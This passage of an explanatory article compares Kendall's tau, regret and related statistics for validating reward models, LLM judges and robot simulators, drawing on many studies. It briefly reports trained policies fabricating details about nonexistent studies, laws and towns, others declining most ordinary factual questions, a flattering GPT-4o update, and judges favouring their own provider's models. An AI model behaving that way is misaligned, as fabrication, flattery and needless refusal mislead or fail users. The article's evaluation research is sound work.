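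More surprisingly, recovery in best-of-5 predicted the loss no better than tau. This measure involves the same kind of decision as best-of-n, but with only five ordinary answers. The loss in a search through 1,280 candidates depends largely on answers that a sample of five rarely contains.

More answers per prompt also mean more labelling. When Wen and colleagues held the total number of answers fixed, adding answers per prompt was generally better than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. When they instead held the number of pairwise comparisons fixed, which is closer to fixing the annotation cost, extra answers per prompt still helped to predict best-of-n results, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no significant advantage for reinforcement learning.

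The choice of test pairs mattered more than the choice of coefficient. Accuracy on RewardBench's original pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.753 with the best-of-n outcome, higher than any statistic in the table for the newly sampled answers. Its correlation with the reinforcement learning outcome was 0.610, lower than all of those statistics. Accuracy on pairs of a middling answer and a poor one best predicted the best-of-n outcome, while accuracy on pairs of a very good answer and a middling one best predicted the reinforcement learning outcome. Wen and colleagues attribute this to how far each method optimises, because reinforcement learning produces better answers and so the reward model must be able to tell good answers apart.

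Testing only on answers from the model about to be optimised did not consistently improve the prediction. The correlation also depended on the prompts. For best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, while accuracy on chat prompts had a correlation of only 0.29. Under reinforcement learning, even accuracy on mathematics predicted the mathematics outcome poorly (0.15), perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the answers to the others.

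### Ranking answers and ranking chatbots

The measure of true utility in these experiments was closely related to the proxies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human judgments instead in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). One part of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has 16,038 human votes between answers from 20 chatbots, and the other has 2,555 questions with checkable answers and 32 attempts at each.

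LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes how the team tested which benchmark scores matter by training nine policies, each with a different reward model. They drew 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama 3.1 8B and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring ones. They then trained a copy of Llama on each set of selections with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a reinforcement-learning loop. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies.

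Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of how well people liked the trained policies, while Kendall's tau and Spearman's coefficient had almost no correlation with how well people liked them. Accuracy is also a rank correlation, computed over two answers at a time, so this result is not evidence against rank correlation in general. The tau in PPE compares a leaderboard of the 20 chatbots, built from the reward model's outputs, with the human leaderboard.

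The next table uses PPE's hard prompts, for which LMArena gives both figures.

| Reward model | Accuracy on votes | Tau over 20 chatbots | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.82 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.78 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.57 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.52 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.77 | 1189 |
| Skywork-8B | 62.4% | 0.72 | 1176 |
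| Skywork-27B | 56.6% | 0.84 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.56 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.68 | 1172 |

On these figures, accuracy has a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with the final Arena score, and tau's is 0.06. Choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy would have given a developer the best policy, while choosing by tau would have led to Skywork-27B and a loss of 43 points, when the largest possible loss was 44. With a gap of 43 points, people prefer the better policy's answer about 56% of the time. The original Llama scored 1178, so training with four of the nine reward models may not have improved it.

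LMArena attributes this to granularity. Accuracy checks every vote separately, while tau first adds up hundreds of judgments on each chatbot. Skywork-27B agrees with barely more than half the votes, but its errors largely cancel out in the totals, so it puts the chatbots in nearly the right order. Errors can't cancel out this way when a reward model has to pick an answer to a single prompt. The post suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training, and the correlation between leaderboards to choose a judge for ranking models.

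The explanation is plausible, but nine reward models are too few to establish it. LMArena's highest correlation for accuracy, 0.80, has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.29 to 0.96, and a correlation of zero over nine models would have one from about -0.66 to 0.66. LMArena also found the 0.80 by trying several ways of combining the prompt categories, and it came from giving most weight to the categories where a reward model did worst. The team reasons that training can exploit a weakness in any one area, so a good average offers little protection.

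The experiment also used a mild form of optimisation, in which each reward model chose among 16 answers that the original Llama had written. LMArena notes that developers who use methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation may find other PPE scores more useful, such as how far the quality of the chosen answers has fallen after 32 attempts.

### What goes into a benchmark

Wen and colleagues found that RewardBench scores predicted outcomes fairly well, but Frick and colleagues found that among the top reward models, higher scores went with worse results after training. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* found that the results of optimised policies correlated only weakly with RewardBench scores but strongly with scores on the paper's own benchmark, RewardMATH, which compares one correct solution with several wrong ones.

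Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared several test designs by how well their scores tracked the degree of overoptimisation. They recommend that good and bad answers differ as little as possible except in correctness, that each test make many comparisons over a wide range of answers, and that the answers come from a variety of models.

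PPE illustrates the first recommendation. On its hard prompts, a baseline that rates answers by their length matched 59.8% of human votes, a higher share than three of the nine reward models in the table achieved. When one answer was correct and the other wrong, the baseline's accuracy was 46%, which is below chance. Rating by length would also score well on a benchmark whose good answers are the longer ones.

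Kim and colleagues found that benchmark designs that tracked overoptimisation extremely closely were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance. They therefore advise benchmark designers to treat the degree of overoptimisation as a useful tool and not as the goal, which applies Goodhart's law to the choice of a benchmark.

RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.87 with downstream performance over 113 reward models. This is much better evidence than a correlation over nine models, and it suggests that the benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones. It is much weaker evidence that the benchmark can identify the best one. Viola points out that a correlation over 113 options must exceed 0.987 to rule out even the largest possible regret, and the RewardBench 2 paper warns that the top-scoring reward model may not produce a good policy.

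### Errors that help training

All these benchmarks count every error against a reward model. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that this can be wrong for policy gradient, the kind of reinforcement learning that developers mostly use on language models. It makes an answer more likely if the answer scores above the policy's current average, and less likely if it scores below. In their simplified model, each answer has a logit, a number that determines its probability, and

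rate of change of an answer's logit = its probability × (its proxy score - the current average proxy score).

Because of the first factor, common answers change faster than rare ones. Suppose a policy gives the best answer, worth 1, in 1% of cases and a mediocre answer, worth 0.8, in 20%. Its other answers are worth -1, so the average is -0.62. If the proxy scores everything correctly, the logit of the mediocre answer rises at a rate of 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, and that of the best answer at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. The mediocre answer becomes more common, and the best one at first becomes even rarer. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average is close to 0.8 and training almost stops.

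Now suppose the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer at -1. The average score is then -0.98, and only the best answer is above it, so the policy moves straight towards that answer. Training is faster even though the proxy is less accurate. In controlled experiments with the same three rewards, Shang and colleagues found that the delay grew as the best answer became rarer.

The theorem bounds training time in terms of p, the initial probability of the best answer. Training takes at most a time proportional to 1/p with the error, and at least a time proportional to 1/p^(14/13) without it. As p shrinks, the difference between these times grows without limit, but the guaranteed ratio grows slowly, rising by a factor of only 1.7 when the best answer becomes a thousand times rarer.

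Other errors do little or no harm. An answer that scores below the average generally loses probability however far below it is, so reversing two such answers usually does no harm unless one of them is the best answer. Errors on very rare answers also have little effect, because those answers hardly influence training. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a search can turn a rare error into the usual result, because the theorem holds for a fixed amount of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the answer has to be. Best-of-n gives no such protection, as Wahi's example showed.

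The helpful error also becomes harmful in best-of-n. With the probabilities above, four candidates include the best answer only 4% of the time, so the choice is usually between the mediocre answer and bad ones. Best-of-4 gets an average true reward of 0.11 with a correct proxy, but -0.57 with the proxy that scores the mediocre answer at -1, the same as the bad ones. Because the same error speeds up one use of the reward model and worsens the results of another, no measure of agreement that ignores the use can rank reward models correctly for both.

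Shang and colleagues used their analysis to define harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalize an error when every answer that people rejected scores below the policy's average. They tested it with 13 reward models, using each to train four small language models, and simulated true reward with a separate reward model. Harm-aware accuracy usually tracked the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually led to less regret. The trends were similar with another data set, another simulation of true reward and a GPT model as the judge.

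The correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help either, so errors on rare answers were probably not the main reason for the weak correlations. Ordinary and harm-aware accuracy both predicted much worse when Shang and colleagues computed them on RewardBench 2 instead of examples from the training set.

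One difficulty is that harm-aware accuracy relies on a guess about which errors are harmless. If a reward model scores both answers below average, it gets full credit, even if the answer people preferred was the best one available. Another is that rankings don't show how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, an earlier paper from the same group, showed that policy gradient learns slowly when a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores. Two reward models can therefore have the same tau but train a policy at very different speeds.

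The theory covers one prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a language model, but its central prediction also appeared in real training. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving it half a point for each instruction could teach it only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. But Shang and colleagues also cite other work in which partial rewards early in training led to a better result for a model that almost never succeeded completely at first.

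### Choosing among existing systems

A team that chooses among finished systems doesn't have to worry about how training will respond to an error. It only needs to know which evaluator leads to the smallest loss. Viola examined this in four large audits, each with many evaluators scored on the same options:

- In machine translation, the evaluators are automatic metrics from the WMT conferences of 2022 to 2025, and each picks one of 10 to 20 translation systems for every type of text.
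- In the choice of training data, they are small language models, and each picks one of 25 data sets for a larger model.
- In best-of-32, they are 14 reward models (including the length baseline), and each picks one of PPE's 32 attempts at a question.
- In architecture search, they are quick scores that rate 15,625 neural network designs before anyone trains them.

Of the 798 pooled correlations in these audits, 766 were vacuous, meaning they ruled out no possible loss. An evaluator with a vacuous correlation may still do well. In the architecture search, every correlation was vacuous, yet choosing by the best score lost only 2.0 percentage points of accuracy, and choosing by the median score lost 5.4. The worst possible choice would have lost 67.

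Viola then asked whether each statistic ranked the evaluators in the same order as their actual regret. The table gives Kendall's tau-b between the two rankings. A value of 1 means that evaluators with better statistics always had lower regret. For translation and best-of-32, the values are medians over several data sets.

| Choice | Vacuous correlations | Pooled correlation | Average within-task correlation | MMRV | Pairwise accuracy |
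|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 673 of 702 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Training data | 10 of 13 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Best-of-32 | 70 of 70 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Architecture search | 13 of 13 | 0.35 | 0.30 | -0.04 | not given |

For translation, comparing two metrics by pooled correlation would identify the one with less regret roughly 66% of the time. Pairwise accuracy would raise that to about 78%, and average within-task tau would do equally well if there were no ties. MMRV did better than pooled correlation on 27 of the 32 translation data sets. Pairwise accuracy did about as well as MMRV, even though it ignores the size of each error and gives a much weaker guarantee.

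In the first three audits, the statistics that compare options only within a task predicted regret better than the pooled correlation did, as they should when the choice is made task by task. When Viola used the metrics to choose a single translation system for all types of text, the statistic that most closely matched the decision again predicted regret best. Pairwise accuracy on the systems' average scores had a tau-b of 0.57 with regret, compared with 0.40 for the Pearson correlation of those averages and 0.28 for the pooled correlation.

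Architecture search is the exception. MMRV was useless for predicting the loss there, and the pooled correlation was only a little better. One likely reason is that MMRV averages over all 15,625 designs, and nearly all of them are irrelevant to which one comes first. Viola also considered a team that trains the 100 top-ranked designs and keeps the best. Spearman's coefficient predicted the regret of that choice poorly, with a tau-b of 0.22. Precision@100, the share of the truly best 100 designs that appear in the shortlist, predicted it much better, with a tau-b of 0.79, although Viola had expected it to do no better than Spearman's coefficient.

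A statistic can rank evaluators well even when none of them is very useful. On 587 of the 702 translation comparisons, using a metric to choose a system for each type of text did worse than using the system with the best average for every type. In best-of-32, a reward model did worse on 30 of 70 comparisons than a rule that always returned the same numbered attempt, such as the seventeenth. Both rules rely on hindsight, since nobody knows beforehand which system or number is best, but an evaluator that reads the answers should beat them easily.

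Past regret did not reliably limit future regret either. Viola found 55 cases in which the same metric judged the same pair of languages in two consecutive years. Regret stayed the same or fell in only 16 of them. The upper limit calculated from the first year's MMRV held in 39 cases, and the much looser limit from the pooled correlation held in 53. Because the systems and texts change from year to year, there is no mathematical guarantee that any of these figures will hold in later years.

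### A proxy designed around the decision

Agreement was high and regret was low in a study of subscription boxes, which send customers a selection of products such as recipes or beauty products. In *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes*, Hu, Ahn and Jasin (2026) consider a company that must choose, for instance, 6 of 60 items and can first send customers a questionnaire. The options are questionnaire formats, which differ in length and in how fine the rating scale is. A longer or finer questionnaire yields more information per reply but fewer replies.

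Hu and colleagues judge a format by its decision loss, which is the regret of the whole box. This is the value of the six best items minus the value of the six the company picks after reading the ratings. Calculating this loss takes a slow simulation. Their proxy makes the calculation much easier by replacing each rating with a normally distributed signal that carries the same amount of information.

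Ratings, however, carry more information about some items than others. If nearly everyone likes an item, one more "like" reveals little about how good it is. The proxy needs a single figure for this information, and Hu and colleagues compared two ways to get it: averaging the information over all the values an item might have, and measuring it at the cutoff between the items that go into the box and the ones that don't. The first two rows of the table are for like-or-dislike ratings with ten replies per item, and a ratio of 1 is perfect.

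| | Information averaged over all values | Information at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error in items' estimated values, divided by actual error | 0.81 | 1.46 |
| Predicted decision loss, divided by actual loss | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Rank correlation with the true order of five formats | 0.57 to 0.67 | 0.81 to 0.95 |

The averaged version is better at predicting how accurately the company will estimate the items' values, but worse at predicting what the company will lose. An estimation error adds to the loss only if it moves an item across the cutoff, and most errors concern items that are clearly in or clearly out. Hu and colleagues show that an item's expected contribution to the loss is roughly the remaining uncertainty about its value, multiplied by half the probability density of its estimate at the cutoff.

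Choosing a format by the cutoff version of the proxy gave a result within about 2% of the best format on average, but the proxy was less reliable in any single case. With ten like-or-dislike replies per item, the company's box under the proxy would have shared only 80% of its items with the box under the full model, although the expected losses were almost equal.

This was an easier test than a reward model or a robot simulator faces. There were only five formats to rank, and the proxy and the truth were two versions of the same model of how customers behave, so the proxy could not be wrong about the customers themselves. Hu and colleagues compared the formats only in simulation. They also tested their method for choosing which items to ask about on real film ratings, where it reduced the loss by 6% to 25% compared with asking equally about every item.

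## Measuring and reading the two together

A team checking a real proxy doesn't know any option's true utility, so it uses a reference measure, such as a few trials of each robot policy or a few ratings of each answer. Random errors in the reference pull tau towards zero and make regret look too large. Errors that the reference shares with the proxy have the opposite effect.

### What noise does to a perfect proxy

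A perfect proxy for the ten options worth 100, 90 and so on down to 10 has a tau of 1 and zero regret. In this example, each measurement of an option has a normal error with a standard deviation of 40 points, about the same as one pass-or-fail trial of a policy that succeeds 80% of the time. Averaging m measurements divides this standard deviation by √m. If the resulting standard deviation is σ, two options that differ by g appear in the right order with probability Φ(g/(σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. Expected tau is the average of 2Φ - 1 over the 45 pairs.

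| Measurements per option | Error of the average | Expected tau | Measured regret, all data | Measured regret, split data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0.69 | 9.9 | -12.5 |
| 16 | 10 | 0.87 | 2.3 | -5.5 |
| 64 | 5 | 0.97 | 0.3 | -1.8 |

With four measurements per option, the perfect proxy appears to have a tau of 0.69 and to lose almost ten points.

The usual way to measure regret is to subtract the measured value of the proxy's pick from the highest measured value. The pick's measured value is right on average, but the highest measured value is too high on average, because a lucky option can overtake A, while bad luck for A matters less when another option can take its place. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that this bias is never negative and is zero only if a truly best option always measures highest.

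Adding more tasks doesn't remove the bias. If a judge picks among ten such answers on each of 1,000 prompts, the best measured value is inflated on every prompt, and the average estimated regret settles near 2.3 instead of zero. Only more measurements per answer reduce the bias. Comparing two proxies on the same options and measurements avoids it, because the best option's value cancels when we subtract one regret from the other.

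### Splitting the measurements

The standard remedy is to pick the best option using half the measurements and estimate its value using the other half. The second half played no part in the choice, so it gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen option's value. But the chosen option is sometimes B or C instead of A, so the estimate is on average below the value of the true best option. Van Hasselt proves that this method never overestimates the best value on average. In the table, it gives the perfect proxy a negative regret, although true regret cannot be negative.

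The split can also be further off than the estimate it replaces, as in every row here. Ten-fold cross-validation picks an option using nine tenths of the data, estimates its value on the remaining tenth, and repeats this with each tenth held out in turn. With 16 measurements' worth of data per option, it would reduce the split's error from -5.5 to about -3.6, which is still larger in size than the ordinary estimate's 2.3. In an example that van Hasselt cites, a classifier's true error rate was 50%. Taking the best result over many settings gave 41.7%, and nested cross-validation gave 54.2%. If all the options are equally good, however, the split is unbiased and the ordinary estimate is at its worst. No estimator is unbiased in every case, so it is sensible to report both, since the true regret lies between them on average.

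Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study a team that chooses by the reference itself, as after an A/B test. They show that

overestimate of the chosen option = overestimate of the best option's value + regret.

With 16 measurements per option, a team that picks the highest-measuring of our ten options loses an average of 3.3 points compared with picking A, the best option. The winner's measured value is on average 2.3 points above A's true value, so it overstates the winner's own true value by 5.6 points. In their simulations, choosing on all the data without any correction gave the lowest regret. A correction is useful afterwards, for predicting how well the chosen option will do.

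### The highest tau a reference allows

We can estimate how good a perfect proxy would look and judge the real one against that. If true utilities and errors are both normal, a formula from Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, gives a perfect proxy an expected tau of

(2/π) × arctan(standard deviation of true utility / standard deviation of error).

Kendall's tau is 0.50 when the error is as large as the spread in utility, and reaching 0.90 requires an error of no more than 16% of the spread. Researchers who ranked genes by how well they separate groups of cancer patients found that noise disturbs a list of the top k options much more than it disturbs tau. The lists of top genes from the experiments they examined were very unreliable.

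The true spread is usually unknown, but a team can collect the ratings twice. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the highest Pearson correlation any predictor could reach against a set of human ratings. The square of that maximum estimates the correlation between two rounds of rating. If two rounds correlate at 0.64, a perfect proxy would correlate with the ratings at 0.80, which in the normal model is a tau of 0.59. A judge that correlates with the same ratings at 0.60 would correlate with true utility at 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, provided its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors.

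### How trial counts limit robot validations

Robotics teams work with few trials. If one policy succeeds in seven of ten trials and another in three, the exact 95% intervals for their true success rates are 35% to 93% and 7% to 65%, so the policy that looks better could be 30 percentage points worse.

Viola applied this reasoning to four published sets of real trials. The fourth column of the table gives the smallest worst-case loss, averaged over tasks, that any choice of policies can achieve if each true rate can lie anywhere in its 95% interval. The last column gives the chance that picking the leader on each task loses no more than five points when the trials are repeated at random with the published rates taken as true.

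| Real trials | Trials per policy and task | Median correlation of a perfect evaluator | Best guarantee, in points | Chance of losing at most five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldGym | 10 | 0.947 | 20.9 | 97% |
| SIMPLER, Google robot | 27 to 75 | 0.987 | 14.5 | 91% |
| SIMPLER, WidowX robot | 24 | 0.947 | 21.7 | 93% |
| AutoEval | 50 | 0.995 | 8.0 | 99.7% |

Even a perfect evaluator can't guarantee a choice within five points on any of these tables. A guarantee has to allow for bad luck in every cell at once, which is very unlikely, so the last column is closer to what a team should expect. A four-task subset of AutoEval's trials just meets the five-point standard, at 4.8 points.

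### A stronger model as the reference

An inexpensive way to get an almost noiseless reference is to treat a larger reward model as the truth. Wen and colleagues did something similar with models of equal size. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) averaged two eight-billion-parameter reward models from different families and used the average to assess proxies built on models of one to two billion parameters. In a check of this reference, two language-model judges from an unrelated family agreed with it on 85% and 86% of 444 pairs.

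Two of the proxies had the same accuracy, 80%. When Wang and colleagues trained policies on them, between 41% and 66% of the rise in proxy score had no matching rise in the reference. Some of that mismatch is harmless. In the normal model, 80% accuracy implies a correlation of about 0.81, so roughly a fifth of the rise would go unmatched even with random errors. Training on the two proxies also produced opposite faults, which could not be predicted from their accuracy alone. Policies trained on one invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in at least 97% of test questions. Policies trained on the other left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy.

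Repeated measurement can't correct a biased reference model. The 2026 paper *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* notes that splitting the data removes the bias from selecting on random noise, but not the bias of a predictive model.

### Errors that proxy and reference share

Suppose option J is a fluent answer with a serious factual error that neither the proxy nor the reference accounts for, so both overrate it by 95 points and rank it first. Measured tau is 1 and measured regret is zero, but true tau is 0.60 and true regret is 90, the largest possible. No calculation on the two sets of scores could reveal this, because they agree completely.

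Language-model judges share many errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. They expected such different designs to make different mistakes. On assistant replies, the four judges' average agreement was 0.66 with each other but only 0.31 with human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When Jev was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% if the errors were independent. The human labels are imperfect too, and part of the gap between the two agreement scores may come from raters following conventions that the written criteria left out.

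*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way this happens. A judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Each judge in that study therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially models from its own provider. A panel of judges doesn't solve the problem. Disagreement within a panel can reveal errors that only one member makes, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement can't reveal an error that all the members make.

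A team needs some evidence from a source that makes different errors from the proxy, such as expert checks, real outcomes or questions with known answers. Wang and colleagues' questions about nonexistent things worked because the honest reply was known in advance. A few hundred such cases can be more informative than thousands of extra verdicts from a model related to the proxy.

### An audit in order

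1. Name the decision. Choosing an answer for each prompt, a single policy for all tasks and a shortlist for further testing each need a different regret. The team should also fix beforehand how much loss it can accept.

2. Sample the options as the decision will meet them. If the product will draw 16 answers from one model, the test should do the same. Landesberg ran the 24-prompt pilot with a single model for this reason.

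3. Add options that the proxy scores very highly. Scoring is cheap, so a team can draw 64 answers to each prompt and send only the winner to the reference. In Wahi's example, the two overrated answers make up only 4% of ordinary answers, but one of them is the winner among 64 about 93% of the time. These winners need a separate report, since mixing them with ordinary answers would give a tau that describes neither group.

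4. Measure utility more than once. For tau, the repeats should cover the whole list. For regret they should go to the options that could plausibly come first or make the shortlist. Hu and colleagues give the example of choosing five recipes from forty, where further ratings of the most and least popular ones would not change the menu. With a large budget, the best plan gives each item a share of the ratings proportional to the square root of its chance of being near the cutoff. In simulations where the company's prior beliefs were correct, their planning rule cut the loss by 15% to 81% compared with equal shares. Choosing the items with the most uncertain values did no better than equal shares. A team that doubts its prior beliefs should collect the ratings in waves.

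5. Compute the statistics. These are tau-b within each task, the share of tied pairs, regret with both estimates of the best value, regret@k, and worst-subset regret, which is the largest gap the proxy ties or reverses. Worst-subset regret is also a maximum of noisy numbers, so it too tends to come out too high.

6. Attach intervals. Landesberg uses the bootstrap, recalculating each statistic on 1,000 random resamples of the prompts. Each resample keeps all the answers to a prompt together, because they are not independent. When the best two options are nearly equal, the ordinary bootstrap can give wrong intervals for the best value even with a lot of data. Berman and colleagues offer an alternative that kept its stated coverage in all their simulations.

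7. Repeat the audit at stronger selection. In one of Wang and colleagues' training runs, the unmatched share of the proxy's gain was 7% after 50 steps and 39% after 600. An audit at step 50 would have looked reassuring. The repeat can be cheap, because the mean utility of the proxy's picks at 4, 16 and 64 candidates shows whether selection still helps, and we can estimate it without knowing the best available answer.

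The results apply to the tasks and options in the audit. Viola calculates how many tasks an audit would need, if they had been drawn at random, to extend a five-point guarantee to new tasks with 95% confidence. It would need 120 if the evaluator was perfect on the tested tasks, and 333 if its guarantee on them was two points. None of the robot tables with published results for every task has more than 17 tasks.

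### Four combinations of tau and regret

There is no universal cutoff for a high tau or a low regret. Tau should be compared with what a perfect proxy would get against the same reference. In our example, with four measurements per option, a tau of 0.69 is excellent. Regret should be compared with the loss from a random pick and from a simple rule, such as always using the policy with the best overall average, whatever the task.

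When tau is high and regret is low, the proxy may be good, it may share errors with the reference, or the options may have been too easy to tell apart. AutoEval's automatic scorer, which grades real robot trials in place of a human supervisor, had an average within-task correlation of 0.94 with the supervised results, and choosing by its scores produced no regret. The next step is to check the proxy against an independent reference on a sample of options that includes top scorers, then repeat the check under stronger selection. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update passed its main checks but would have failed a test for flattery.

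A high tau with a high regret suggests a few errors near the top of the ranking that lose a lot of utility. Wahi's proxy has a tau of 0.88 on ordinary answers and an expected regret of 0.55 after a search through 64 answers. In a real case, SIMPLER's scores, averaged over visual variations of each scene, had a pooled correlation of 0.83 with real success rates. Following those scores lost 19.7 points per task, about twice the 9.7 lost by using the best overall policy on every task. If the correlation is pooled, differences between tasks may be inflating it, so the first step is to recompute it within tasks. The next is to measure the proxy's top-ranked option again and look for features that the proxy overrates. A shortlist of the top-ranked options may still be usable. Viola estimates that testing only the top few policies on real robots would save between 21% and 100% of the robot trials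 in seven of eight validations, taking the published success rates as exact.

Several situations produce a low tau with a low regret. The options may be so close in value that their order hardly matters, or the reference may be too noisy to show the order. The errors may all lie among options nobody would choose. In training, the errors may be of the kinds that Shang and colleagues call benign or beneficial. The proxy may also have ranked a good option first by luck, as Proxy 2 would have if its top two places were due to chance. SIMPLER's scores had a pooled correlation of only 0.45 with AutoEval's real trials, but choosing one policy for all tasks by its average SIMPLER score gave zero regret. Removing the best options and recalculating regret tests for luck, and repeating the measurements to see whether tau rises tests for noise.

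If tau is low and regret is high, the proxy is probably unsuitable for the decision, though a noisy reference with few measurements can produce the same picture. On AutoEval's tasks, using SIMPLER to choose a policy separately for each task lost 41.5 points, while using it to choose one policy for all tasks lost 25.5, so the same evaluator can fall under two of the four combinations depending on the decision. Noise does not explain the result, because Viola finds that SIMPLER's choice on one task loses at least 16.5 points even after allowing for chance in both sets of trials. Before discarding such a proxy, a team should check its ties and the format of its questions, because some judges give two answers the same grade but can tell them apart in a direct comparison.

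### The validation card

Viola proposes that anyone who validates an evaluator publish a short card with three items.

| Item | What it contains | Who already publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Both tables | Real results and evaluator scores for every policy on every task, the number of trials behind each result, and the regret of each decision | Six papers and the WMT translation conference give both tables; four real experiments give trial counts |
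| If the tables can't be published | MMRV with the number of policies, whether the top score is ever tied, each policy's real and evaluator averages, and worst-subset regret for both kinds of choice | 48 of 52 robot validations give MMRV |
| Decision and scope | The choice the evaluator is meant for, and the tasks and policies covered | Nobody in full |

The second item on the card includes two kinds of number because MMRV concerns the choice of a policy for each task, while the averages concern the choice of one policy for all tasks. A team may also report a correlation, marked as pooled or within-task, but not on its own. An error that the proxy shares with the reference would not show up on the card, so a team that used a model or a panel of judges as its reference should say which model or judges it used.

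Publishing the card takes no new experiments. WorldGym's two tables hold 102 success rates, but the real and simulated averages for its three policies are only six numbers. Readers can then calculate the possible loss for their own choice, and Viola has released software that does this.

Stronger claims need more trials. AutoEval ran 50 trials for each of six policies on each of five tasks, or 1,500 in all. Its scorer's choices had zero regret in those trials, but if we allow for chance in both the scores and the real results, we can guarantee only that their regret is at most 30 points. Lowering that limit to five points would take about 1,000 trials per policy on each task, or 30,000 in all.
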